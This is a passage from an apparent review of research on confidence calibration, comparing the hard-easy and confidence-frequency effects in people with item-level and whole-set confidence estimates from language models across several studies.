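In Rouault, Dayan and Fleming's study, by contrast, longer blocks improved people's choices only when at least one of the two tasks gave feedback. Lee and colleagues suggest that their observers had an easier job because each set was short and its patterns came one after another, while the two tasks in the earlier study alternated at random. In both studies, people chose which of two performances was better, and someone who underestimates both by 15 points will still choose correctly. The studies therefore explain how people rank sets by their confidence, but not much about why the estimated number is too low.

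### Which causes need a memory of past performance

The explanations differ in the kind of memory they require, and therefore in the systems to which they could apply.

| Cause | Memory it needs | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier tests | Earlier results, or a stored belief about them | The global estimate hardly changes between easy and hard sets |
| Neglect of the background rate in single cases | None for the item; a general belief about ability for the total | Giving the rate with each item closes the gap |
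| Neglect of guesses | The guesses made in this set | The gap grows with the share of guesses |
| Counting only the certain answers | The confidences given in this set | The global estimate follows the number of answers marked 100% |
| Random error in item judgments | None | Mean item confidence is too high on hard sets, while the global estimate stays the same |

Only the reference-class theory requires a record of earlier tests, though a general belief about one's ability from another source could replace that record. Under this theory, the direction of the gap also depends on the record. A system with a history of difficult tests should underestimate its total on an ordinary set, as the Konstanz students did. If its earlier tests were easy, or if others have described it as highly capable, its global estimate could exceed its mean item confidence.

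Leaving out correct guesses should lower people's estimates most on questions with two options, where a pure guess is right half the time. With four options, a guess is right only a quarter of the time, so ignoring it lowers the estimated total by an average of a quarter of a correct answer instead of half. On open questions, the effect should be close to zero because a blind guess is almost never right. A gap that stayed the same size across all three formats would need a different explanation.

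A system can average or count its item confidences only if it has access to them. If it answers all the questions in one session, it can look back at what it said, and its global estimate may then follow its item confidences. If it answers each question in a fresh session, it can't see its earlier responses, so it must base any global estimate on the questions themselves or on a general belief about its ability. Comparing the two arrangements on the same questions would show how much the global estimate depends on item confidences.

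## The hard-easy effect in people and in models

People tend to look overconfident on hard sets of questions, while on easier sets the overconfidence shrinks or turns into underconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to this hard-easy effect in 1977, using general-knowledge questions with two options. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence where people got fewer than about 75% of the answers right, and underconfidence where they got more.

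The pattern arises whenever estimates move less than accuracy does. Suppose that a person's estimates follow the rule

estimate = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.375

For example, a person might estimate 65% on a set of questions where they get 55% right, and 85% on a set where they get 95% right. They are ten points overconfident on the first set and ten points underconfident on the second, because their estimate rises by only 20 points while their accuracy rises by 40. If the estimate rises linearly with accuracy, it is exact at 75%. Over equal numbers of questions from both sets, accuracy and the estimates both average 75%, so this person has no general tendency to exaggerate.

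Both item confidences and global estimates can show the hard-easy effect, but they may switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at different levels of difficulty. In the first experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, mean item confidence was only 4.1 points higher on the easier city questions than on the general-knowledge questions, so it was almost as insensitive to difficulty as the global estimate. Yet a researcher with only the global estimates would have seen underconfidence on both sets.

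### A prior expectation and a noisy signal

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that even a sensible person's estimates would move too little. They first separate three things that psychologists had all called overconfidence:

- Overestimation is believing that you did better than you did.
- Overplacement is believing that you did better than other people by more than you really did.
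- Overprecision is being too certain that a belief is accurate, for example by giving too narrow a range for your score.

Researchers can distinguish overestimation from overprecision using global estimates, but not using confidence in a single answer, because someone who is too sure of an answer also overestimates their chance of being right. For example, a student may be far too certain of having failed an exam that they passed, which combines overprecision with underestimation.

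In their model, a person expects a score of m before taking a quiz. The true score x is the sum of the quiz's average score S, which depends on how easy it is, and the person's own luck or skill L. After the quiz the person doesn't know x, but has a gut feeling y, which equals x plus a random error E. The best estimate then combines the prior expectation with the gut feeling:

estimate = w × m + (1 − w) × y, with w = v_E / (v_S + v_L + v_E)

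Here v_S, v_L and v_E are the variances of the three components. A noisier gut feeling gets less weight. (The article prints v_L + v_E in the numerator, but that is the weight for estimating the quiz's average score S. It would leave some weight on the prior even if the gut feeling were perfect, which contradicts the article's explanation.) Since y equals x on average, the estimate tends to fall between the prior expectation and the true score, so it tends to be too high after an unexpectedly hard quiz and too low after an unexpectedly easy one. The rule in the first example is this formula with w = 0.5 and m = 75%.

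People know even less about how others did, so their estimates of others' scores stay even closer to the prior. After a hard quiz, they should therefore overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than others. After an easy quiz, they should underestimate their own score but believe they did better than others.

Moore and Healy tested these predictions with 82 students, who each took an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each of six topics. Each of the 18 quizzes had ten questions. Before and after every quiz, the students gave a probability for each possible score from 0 to 10, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. A proper scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities. Moore and Healy used the average of each distribution as the student's estimate. These estimates are global because the students estimated total scores without rating single answers.

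| Quiz | Actual score | Estimate after the quiz | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | 0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | 0.79 | −1.36 |

Overestimation and overplacement correlated at −0.64 across the 18 quizzes, so a single trait of "overconfidence" is unlikely to produce both. Students who gave wider ranges for their own score also made larger errors in the predicted direction, with correlations of 0.45 on easy quizzes and 0.47 on hard ones. The students all saw their true scores after every quiz, but their errors did not shrink steadily over the 18 rounds. The model predicts this, since a person who already combines the evidence sensibly has little to correct.

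The fit is less good in one respect. Before the quizzes the students expected to score 5.36 on average, so their estimates should have been exact at about that score, but they were exact at about 7. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information on easy quizzes, where they can tell whether they know an answer. The scale's lower limit may also have contributed, because someone who scores 0.71 out of ten has far more room to overestimate than to underestimate. The hard-easy effect was also small, since estimates differed between the hard and easy quizzes by 88% as much as scores did.

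Overprecision did not reverse with difficulty. The ranges to which students assigned about 90% probability contained the actual score 73% of the time. They were too narrow at all three difficulty levels, which the model doesn't explain.

### Bias or artefact

If sensible estimates produce the effect, it may not be evidence of a fault in people's reasoning. Some psychologists go further and attribute most of the effect to how researchers choose questions and analyze the answers.

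The first argument concerns regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme values on one noisy measure to go with less extreme values on another. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, address an apparent contradiction between two fields. Researchers in one field sorted judgments by the true probability and generally found underconfidence, while those in the other sorted them by the stated probability and found overconfidence. Random error in the judgments can produce both results from the same data.

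The hard-easy effect can appear even when a person's estimates are perfectly calibrated. Suppose that half of all question sets are hard, with 55% accuracy, and half are easy, with 95%. After finishing a set, a person can tell which kind it was three times out of four. Their best estimate of their accuracy is then 85% when the set seemed easy (0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 55) and 65% when it seemed hard. These estimates are perfectly calibrated because accuracy averages 85% on the sets they estimate at 85%, and 65% on those they estimate at 65%. But if a researcher sorts the sets by actual difficulty, the average estimate is 70% on the hard sets and 80% on the easy ones, so the person looks 15 points overconfident on the hard sets and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones.

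Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, accept that statistics alone would produce a hard-easy effect, but they reply that the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy doesn't depend on how the answers are sorted. In the example, that difference is zero. Regression can therefore explain overconfidence on hard sets and underconfidence on easy ones, but it cannot by itself explain why confidence exceeds accuracy over a fair mix of both.

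The second argument concerns what counts as a fair mix of questions. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips had already warned in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976) that a short test may contain too many deceptive questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Gigerenzer and colleagues hold that such questions cause both the hard-easy effect and overconfidence in single answers. If so, sampling questions at random should remove both.

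Random sampling of questions did not remove the hard-easy effect, according to Brenner and colleagues. They cite a summary of about 25 sets of results, all from randomly sampled questions. People were overconfident in all five sets with accuracy of 65% or less, by an average of seven percentage points, and underconfident in all four sets with accuracy above 78%, by an average of five.

Juslin and colleagues answered with a larger review of two-option questions, covering 35 randomly sampled sets and 95 sets selected in other ways. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 72% on the random sets and 64% on the selected ones, so nearly all the overconfidence was in the selected sets. Difficulty does not fully explain this difference. Among hard sets with the same accuracy, about 65%, overconfidence was ten points on the selected sets and five on the random ones. The way questions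 are chosen therefore affects overconfidence on hard sets, but some overconfidence remains even when they are chosen at random.

Juslin and colleagues then ask how much of the hard-easy effect comes from the measurements themselves. They describe two problems besides regression:

1. At the top of the confidence scale, random errors in reporting can only lower confidence, and at the bottom they can only raise it.
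2. Measured accuracy enters the comparison twice, once as the measure of difficulty and once in the subtraction that gives overconfidence. Imagine four groups who all have a true accuracy of 75% and a confidence of 75%. By chance they get 80%, 70%, 80% and 70% right. The groups that got 80% now look five points underconfident and the others five points overconfident, a perfect hard-easy effect in data that contain none.

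To remove the second problem, Juslin and colleagues measured difficulty on half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. They used a model of reporting errors to estimate the effect of the first problem. In 17 random sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for every ten-point rise in accuracy before correction. After both corrections it fell by 2.0 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the 95% confidence interval includes falls as large as 4.7 points, so the data do not rule out a substantial effect. They also warn that errors may build up when one correction follows another.

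*Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic* (Hoffrage, 2011) reports two attempts to vary difficulty while keeping the sampling method the same. The first failed because German students did about as well on pairs of American cities (76.0%) as on pairs of German ones (75.7%). In the second, 100 students compared famous people from a single list. They got 57.1% right and were 5.2 points overconfident when asked who had lived longer, and got 73.5% right and were 3.3 points overconfident when asked who had been born earlier. Accuracy therefore differed by 16 points but overconfidence by only about two, although neither set was easy enough to show whether people would become underconfident.

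For general-knowledge questions, then, much of the effect's apparent size comes from selection and measurement. Juslin and colleagues distinguish regression caused by measurement error from a repeatable mismatch between confidence and true accuracy, and they regard the mismatch as more genuine. Someone who relies on an estimate for a hard task will still expect too much, whether the estimate came from faulty reasoning or from a reasonable guess based on poor information.

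### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Researchers can repeat these tests on language models with thousands of questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), compares models with Moore and Healy's participants. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, by Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, including Moore (2026), tests how item-level confidence changes with difficulty in 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. Five are what their makers call reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers classed the other six as chat models.

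On the multiple-choice sets, each model gave its reasoning, an answer and a probability for every option. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option, after rescaling where the probabilities did not add up to one. Across all six sets, the models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. (An average of the results for each set, weighted by the number of questions, gives lower figures of about 81% and 72%, but the same excess of nine points.)

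The excess varies widely between sets. The table averages the published results over the 11 models.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | Mean item confidence (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12.4 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions | 82.0 | 92.4 | 10.5 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school test | 58.6 | 84.0 | 25.5 |
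| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 53.4 | 60.6 | 7.2 |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 52.1 | 68.9 | 16.8 |

The first four rows look like a strong hard-easy effect, because the models are underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles. HaluEval doesn't belong in the comparison because the models there judged answers that the researchers had supplied. About half of those answers were false, so 52.1% is the share of true answers in the set and does not measure how hard the task was.

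The averages also hide large differences between models. Four models solved more than 95% of the logic puzzles. The other seven solved between 29% and 45%, with average confidences from 64% to 90%. On these puzzles, o3, one of the top four, was 15 points underconfident, while GPT-4o was almost 50 points overconfident. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

These comparisons are still open to the same objections as the studies of people. The question sets differ in topic, number of options and how their makers chose the questions, and difficulty is measured by the models' own accuracy.

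### Difficulty from life tables

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to avoid these problems. Given a person's sex and the age they have reached, the model guesses their age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, a model might guess 78 for an American man who has reached 25, and give a 35% probability of being within five years.

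The researchers did not score such a guess against one man's death. They calculated its true probability of success from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess k and a range of r years on either side,

P(success) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the probability that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability of dying at that age after reaching it. The tables also give the best possible guess for each question. Its probability of success sets a ceiling, and difficulty is one minus that ceiling. Predicting the death of a man of 80 to within 20 years is easy. Predicting the death of someone known only to be a man, to within one year, is almost impossible, and anyone can see this from the question.

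At the narrowest range, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. At the widest range, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points, 56% of the 82-point rise in the true probability. On a straight line between these two results, overconfidence changes to underconfidence at a true probability of about 66%.

Michael and colleagues also calculated a coefficient for each model that measures how strongly overconfidence rises with difficulty. A coefficient of 0 would mean that overconfidence does not rise at all, while 1 means roughly that confidence stays the same however hard the question is.

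| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success (%) | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| Mean item confidence (%) | 53.5 | 66.5 |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Difficulty coefficient | 0.168 | 0.732 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |

When the ceiling falls by ten points, overconfidence rises by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in the chat models. The two groups guessed almost equally well, close to the average ceiling of 56.8%, so the difference comes from their confidence, not their skill. Claude Haiku 3 had a coefficient of 0.996, and its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly responded to difficulty. The two groups overlap, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model in this study, had a coefficient of 0.192, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.327.

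This design removes some of the reasons to think the effect is an artefact. Nobody picked the questions for being tricky. The life tables determine both difficulty and the probability of success, so a lucky run of answers cannot make a set look easy and the model underconfident at the same time. Confidence could also range from 0% to 100%, whereas the human experiments had a floor of 50%.

The ends of the scale may still contribute, because a true probability of 9.6% leaves more room for errors upward than downward. Regression may also contribute, since any noisy judgment of the probability will track it imperfectly. But Moore and Healy's explanation assumes that people are unsure how hard a task was, and LifeEval states the range in the question. A model that gives nearly the same confidence for one year as for 20 makes little use of that information.

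Some models may have learned the life tables in training. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' reasoning for signs of this. Strong evidence appeared in 22% of all responses, including about 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% of those from o3. Among the responses without such evidence, the average coefficients were 0.197 and 0.728, almost the same as before. But the three models with the most signs of memorization had at most 45 of these responses each, and o3's coefficient rose from 0.189 to 0.412. The results are firmer for the two Claude Sonnet models, which had most of their responses left and coefficients of 0.177 and 0.264.

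All 11 models are now at least a year old, and the gap between the two groups suggests that the size of the effect depends on how a model works. Applying these coefficients to the models of late 2026 would require a new test.

### One correction for easy and hard work

The simplest remedy for overconfidence is to measure it on a sample of checked answers and subtract the average excess from every later estimate. With a hard-easy effect, this lowers estimates too much on easy work and too little on hard work. The person from the first example estimates 65% on hard sets and 85% on easy ones. If the sample contains three hard sets for every easy one, the average estimate is 70% and average accuracy is 65%, so the correction is five points. On hard sets the new estimate is 60%, which is still five points too high. On easy sets it is 80%, which is 15 points too low instead of ten.

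The same happens with the models in Michael and colleagues' study. Subtracting their overall overconfidence of nine points would lower average confidence on the logic puzzles from 84% to 75%, still above the accuracy of 59%, and on the reading questions from 82% to 73%, further below the accuracy of 94%.

A correction can instead stretch the estimates. In the invented example, the rule accuracy = 2 × estimate − 0.75 turns 65% into 55% and 85% into 95%, which are the actual accuracies. This works only if the same estimate always goes with the same accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 86% on the logic puzzles, where it got 36% right, and 79% on the reading questions, where it got 93% right. No rule that keeps the estimates in the same order could turn 86% into 36% and 79% into 93%.

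A well-calibrated system can become miscalibrated when the mix of tasks changes. The person who judged difficulty correctly three times out of four needed no correction over equal numbers of hard and easy sets, but would be 15 points overconfident on hard sets alone. Similarly, a correction fitted on short tasks could mislead someone reading an agent's forecasts on a harder benchmark.

Separate corrections for easy and hard work would avoid this, but they require a measure of difficulty that is available before anyone has checked the answers. LifeEval has such a measure, the range of years, but most real tasks do not. Asking the model to rate the difficulty is a risky substitute. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models on a graduate economics exam, found that adding an irrelevant detail did the most damage on problems the models had rated as easy.

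## What language models say about single answers and about whole sets

Two studies from 2025 asked language models both how sure they were of each answer and how many answers in a set were right. In both studies, models that did well on one judgment often did badly on the other. The models did not consistently show the human confidence-frequency effect, in which people's average confidence in single answers exceeds their estimate of the percentage they got right by about 15 points. The gap varied across models and depended largely on whether the model had answered the questions before it estimated the total.

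### Five tasks for people and chatbots

Cash and colleagues gave five tasks to people and to several free chatbots between late 2023 and early 2025. The first was the football task described earlier. In the second, participants picked Academy Award winners from five nominees the day before the ceremony. In the third, they named objects from amateurs' 20-second sketches. In the fourth, they answered trivia questions that are hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. In the fifth, they answered questions about an unnamed American university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. The university data were not public, so nobody could find the answers online.

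| Task | Questions | People | Chatbots (number of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 12 to 16 a week | 502 | ChatGPT-3.5 (9), Bard (10) |
| Academy Awards | 9 | 106 | ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Ultra (15 each) |
| Sketches | 20 | 164 | ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 each) |
| Trivia | 22 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100 each) |
| University | 30 | 110 | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 (100 each) |

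People and chatbots rated their confidence after each answer and estimated their total score at the end. In the last three tasks, they also forecast their score before starting, after a short practice round that showed the correct answers. The researchers ran the chatbots by hand in the ordinary chat window, so a chatbot's earlier answers and confidence ratings should still have been in the conversation when it estimated its total.

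The next table gives the average results for the three tasks with forecasts. The AUROC pools all the answers from one group of people or one chatbot.

| Task and participant | Right | Forecast | Estimate afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20): people | 12.38 | 13.10 | 12.87 | 0.79 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT | 12.50 | 13.23 | 16.07 | 0.76 |
| Sketches: Gemini | 0.93 | 10.03 | 14.40 | 0.74 |
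| Trivia (22): people | 11.52 | 11.15 | 9.69 | 0.50 |
| Trivia: ChatGPT | 13.81 | 17.14 | 17.21 | 0.57 |
| Trivia: Gemini | 9.82 | 14.76 | 16.47 | 0.62 |
| Trivia: Sonnet | 16.16 | 14.11 | 15.06 | 0.65 |
| Trivia: Haiku | 13.16 | 14.76 | 13.69 | 0.48 |
| University (30): people | 15.45 | 17.96 | 16.72 | 0.52 |
| University: ChatGPT | 16.30 | 22.69 | 22.92 | 0.54 |
| University: Gemini | 16.68 | 17.75 | 20.24 | 0.58 |
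| University: Sonnet | 19.28 | 18.94 | 20.26 | 0.52 |
| University: Haiku | 14.10 | 18.04 | 17.48 | 0.54 |

### Why a good total and good discrimination can come apart

Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 but afterwards estimated that it had named more than 14 in 20. Although this global estimate was almost useless, its item confidences still carried information, because a right guess had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 74% of pairs. That figure is imprecise because Gemini named only about 28 of 600 sketches correctly, but its 95% confidence interval, 62% to 85%, is entirely above the 50% expected by chance.

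Claude Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on the university questions. Its forecasts of its total score were off by only 1.08 questions out of 30 on average, but its confidence in single answers barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A user could have relied on the forecasts but would have had little help in deciding which answers to check.

The Academy Awards task showed both patterns. Gemini picked 6.13 winners out of nine on average and estimated 6.13, with an AUROC of 0.58. ChatGPT picked 5.20 and estimated 5.83, a slightly less accurate estimate, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.75. These results are less certain than those from the later tasks because each model had 15 runs.

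Sonnet's accurate forecast on the university questions may be partly luck. Sonnet 3.7 forecast that it would get 63% of them right and got 64%, but Sonnet 3.5 forecast nearly the same score, 64%, on the trivia questions and got 73%. ChatGPT-4o took both tests and lowered its forecast only from 78% on the trivia questions to 76% on the university questions, although its accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. Haiku 3.5 lowered its forecast more, by seven points, when its accuracy fell by 13.

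A hundred runs of one chatbot also differ from a sample of 100 people. Every run used the same questions and the chatbot tended to repeat itself, so a close match over 100 runs is closer to one success than to 100 separate ones. On the trivia questions, the estimates ChatGPT gave afterwards had a standard deviation of 0.66 questions, compared with 3.78 for people.

Giving nearly the same estimate each time can be an advantage. ChatGPT's weekly football estimates stayed near 67%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, while its accuracy varied by 12.5 points. With about 15 games a week, luck alone would make accuracy vary by about 12 points, so a nearly constant estimate was sensible. People's estimates varied much more, and their average error was 15.7 points, compared with ChatGPT's 9.4.

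Discrimination depended more on the task than on who attempted it. All three groups reached an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.79 on the sketches, where a participant can often see that a drawing is unreadable. No group exceeded 0.58 on the university questions. People and ChatGPT tended to be confident about the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.88 between their average confidence for each word. The correlation was only 0.17 on the trivia questions.

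Across all the tasks, Cash and colleagues compared the errors in people's and chatbots' global estimates 24 times. The chatbots did better in 13 comparisons, worse in seven and about equally well in four. On discrimination, they did better in ten of 28 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in the other 14. Neither group has a general advantage large enough to predict the result for a new task.

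### How estimates changed after the task

People's average estimate fell after all three tasks with forecasts. The chatbots raised their estimates in eight of ten cases, and Haiku lowered its estimate in the other two. After the task, nine of the ten chatbot estimates were too high. The exception was Sonnet's estimate on the trivia questions.

Cash and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as the feeling of struggling to remember, while most chatbots do not. The average errors on the sketches partly support this. People's error fell from 2.95 to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67 and Gemini's from 9.10 to 13.47.

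However, an estimate can become more accurate without any learning if it happens to move in the right direction. Sonnet raised its estimate after both tests. This reduced its error on the trivia questions, where its forecast had been too low, and increased its error on the university questions, where its forecast had been about right. Haiku's forecasts were too high both times, so a habit of lowering estimates would have helped it as much as insight into its own performance.

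If everyone moves their estimate by the same amount, the average absolute error cannot change by more than that amount. On the sketches, people's average estimate fell by only 0.23 but their error fell by 0.59, so some of them must have corrected their own estimates, up or down, towards their true scores. Haiku's error fell by 0.43 on the trivia questions and 0.34 on the university questions, while its average estimate fell by 1.07 and 0.56, so a uniform shift could explain both improvements. It could also explain people's improvement on the university questions. Only people's results on the sketches are therefore clear evidence of learning from experience.

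The practice round may also have contributed to the chatbots' rising estimates. They made their forecasts just after seeing their practice answers corrected. They then gave 20 or more answers without correction, and by then the only direct evidence of their mistakes was further back in the conversation.

### What these sessions reveal about the gap

Because the same participants gave both kinds of judgment, this study could show directly whether chatbots have the same gap between the two as humans. The article compares each judgment with accuracy but does not report mean item confidence for any task. Its supplement lists average confidence for each question in the last three tasks, so a reader could calculate the gap for those.

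On the trivia questions, people's average confidence in single answers was at least six points higher than their estimate for the whole set, which is the usual direction for people. The response scale did not allow confidence below 50%, so their mean item confidence was at least 50%. Their average estimate afterwards was 9.69 out of 22, or 44%, which is worse than guessing. ChatGPT estimated 78%, so its mean item confidence could have been anywhere from 28 points below its estimate to 22 points above it.

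### Three ways of asking about ten questions

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues looked more closely at the gap by asking about the same questions in several ways. They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the expert questions came from GPQA, a test written by people who had doctorates or were working towards them. The main experiment used Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in the first half of 2024.

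Three of the methods matter most here:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence in that answer.
2. The model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right.
3. The model reads ten questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any. A separate prompt collects the answers.

Xu and colleagues call the third method answer-free confidence estimation. They scored all three methods by expected calibration error (ECE), treating an estimate of seven out of ten as a confidence of 70%. The table shows the average ECE, in percentage points, over the nine combinations of subject and level.

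| Model | Confidence per answer | Count after answering | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

These averages come from the nine individual results for each model. The preprint's column of averages swaps the figures for Claude 3 and GPT-4o, even in the second version. As a result, the text gives GPT-4o's reductions in error as 58.4% compared with confidence per answer and 63.8% compared with a count after answering. Those are roughly Claude 3's reductions. The correct figures for GPT-4o are 43% and 26%.

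The answer-free count has the lowest average error of the three methods for every model, but other ways of assessing single answers come close for some models. When Claude 3 listed several guesses with a probability for each, its average error was 16.3 points, less than half its error with the plain question. Using the probability of the answer's first token, Llama 3 had an average error of 16.7 points. Unlike a count, these methods also give a probability for each answer.

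### Separating the count from its timing

With the answer-free method, the model judges a whole set instead of a single answer, and does so before answering. Ordinary confidence differs on both points, but the count after answering can separate their effects. Comparing that count with confidence per answer mainly shows the effect of asking about a set, and comparing it with the answer-free count shows the effect of having answered.

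Average confidence is more useful than ECE for this purpose, and Xu and colleagues report it for some of their tests. The next table shows their results for expert physics, including those for four models from their additional experiments. The last two columns give the gap, which is mean item confidence minus each kind of count.

| Model | Mean item confidence (%) | Count after answering (%) | Count without answering (%) | Gap, after answering | Gap, without answering |
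|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.0 | 92.8 | 71.7 | 6.2 | 27.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.1 | 81.1 | 53.3 | 1.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 83.2 | 81.1 | 73.9 | 2.1 | 9.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.5 | 89.4 | 70.6 | −1.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | at most 86.7 | 70.6 | 57.8 | at most 16.1 | at most 28.9 |

The article does not give GPT-4o's mean item confidence on this set. The mean cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, or 43.3 + 43.4 = 86.7, because ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the same answers. For the other four models, this sum is within 0.1 points of the published mean, so GPT-4o's mean is probably also close to 86.7.

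In the first four models, asking about the whole set lowered the estimate by only about two points on average. Asking before the model had answered lowered it by another 19 points. For GPT-4o, the two changes lowered the estimate by similar amounts, about 16 and 13 points. All the estimates were still too high, since these models got between 32% and 43% of the questions right.

GPT-4o's counts also followed difficulty better than its item confidences. Between high-school biology and expert chemistry, its accuracy fell by 56 to 60 points, depending on the method. The count it gave without answering the questions fell by 48 points, and the count it gave after answering them fell by 30. Its mean item confidence probably fell by no more than about 14 points.

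Xu and colleagues suggest that the effort of producing facts leads a model to default to a typical level of confidence, regardless of difficulty. Another possible reason is that models are overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to come from them than when it appears to come from the user. A model that counts after answering has ten of its own answers in its context, unlike a model that only reads the questions. This would also fit Cash and colleagues' study, in which chatbots' estimates usually rose after they had done the task.

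Neither explanation implies that confidence given before answering is generally better. The missing comparison is the model's confidence on each single question before answering it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) collected such forecasts for 1,140 short programming tasks, and every model's average forecast exceeded its actual success rate. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) found that confidence in two newer models generally matched accuracy better after answering than before. These studies used different tasks from those of Xu and colleagues, so they cannot settle this, but they suggest that leaving out the answers helps most when the model is also judging a whole set.

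Reasoning models also make it harder to get an answer-free estimate, because they can work out an answer in hidden text before giving the estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* avoids this on the short tasks by using only models without reasoning or with reasoning turned off. A researcher repeating the method on current models would have to do the same to be sure the estimates are answer-free.

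### Calibration error on counts and on answers

The table of average errors compares ECE for single answers with ECE for counts, but these are different quantities. Errors that cancel within a set don't show up in a count, which makes counts look better than the confidences behind them. For example, a model might give 0.9 to half its answers and 0.5 to the other half, but get 70% right in each. Its item-level ECE is 20 points, yet its count of seven out of ten would be right on average.

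Having few sets has the opposite effect. If errors are independent, a correct expectation of seven right answers out of ten will still differ from the actual score by 1.1 on average, purely by chance. The published accuracies for expert biology are all multiples of 1/70, so that subject seems to have had only seven sets of ten questions, too few for chance differences to cancel out much.

Measuring only how far a model overestimates its accuracy avoids both problems, and on this measure counting without answering still does better for hard questions. On expert physics, GPT-4o overestimated its accuracy by about 43 points when it rated single answers, by 30 when it estimated its number of correct answers after answering, and by 17 when it estimated that number without answering. On high-school physics, by contrast, it overestimated by 13 points after answering and by 15 without answering.

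On easy sets, the answer-free count can increase the error. Llama 3 got 90% of the college biology questions right, and its error rose from 1.4 points with confidence per answer to 17.1 with the answer-free count. A model that gets 90% right cannot overestimate itself by more than ten points, so many of these counts must have been too low. Claude 3's error on the same subject rose from 4.2 to 17.1 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks.

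The length of the set matters too. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o with five questions at a time instead of ten, the count after answering, averaged over the nine subjects, rose from 85.1% to 91.5%, although accuracy changed by less than a point. The answer-free count rose from 80.1% to 83.8%. Xu and colleagues saw no substantial difference between the two lengths, but these figures do show one. The order of the questions made almost no difference.

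Gigerenzer and colleagues found that people's estimates also rise when the set is short. Rounding to the most likely whole number may explain part of the rise in both people and models. If every answer has a 90% chance of being right, the most likely total is nine out of ten but five out of five. GPT-4o's average estimates on college physics were 88% for sets of ten and 99% for sets of five.

A model's global estimate can also depend on the role it is asked to play. Xu and colleagues asked the three main models to play an expert or a layperson and to estimate that person's score with the answer-free method. Their estimates were much higher for the expert and lower for the layperson, but their actual accuracy hardly changed. Stated identities also affected the estimates. Llama 3 and Claude 3 gave lower estimates when they played women than when they played men, with almost the same accuracy.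 GPT-4o's estimates varied much less between such roles.

### Whether models show the confidence-frequency effect

In the human experiments, people rated each answer and then estimated their total. The closest match in Xu and colleagues' study is the count after answering. On expert physics, the gap between item confidence and this count was about 16 points for GPT-4o, close to the human figure, but between −2 and 6 points for the other four models in the table.

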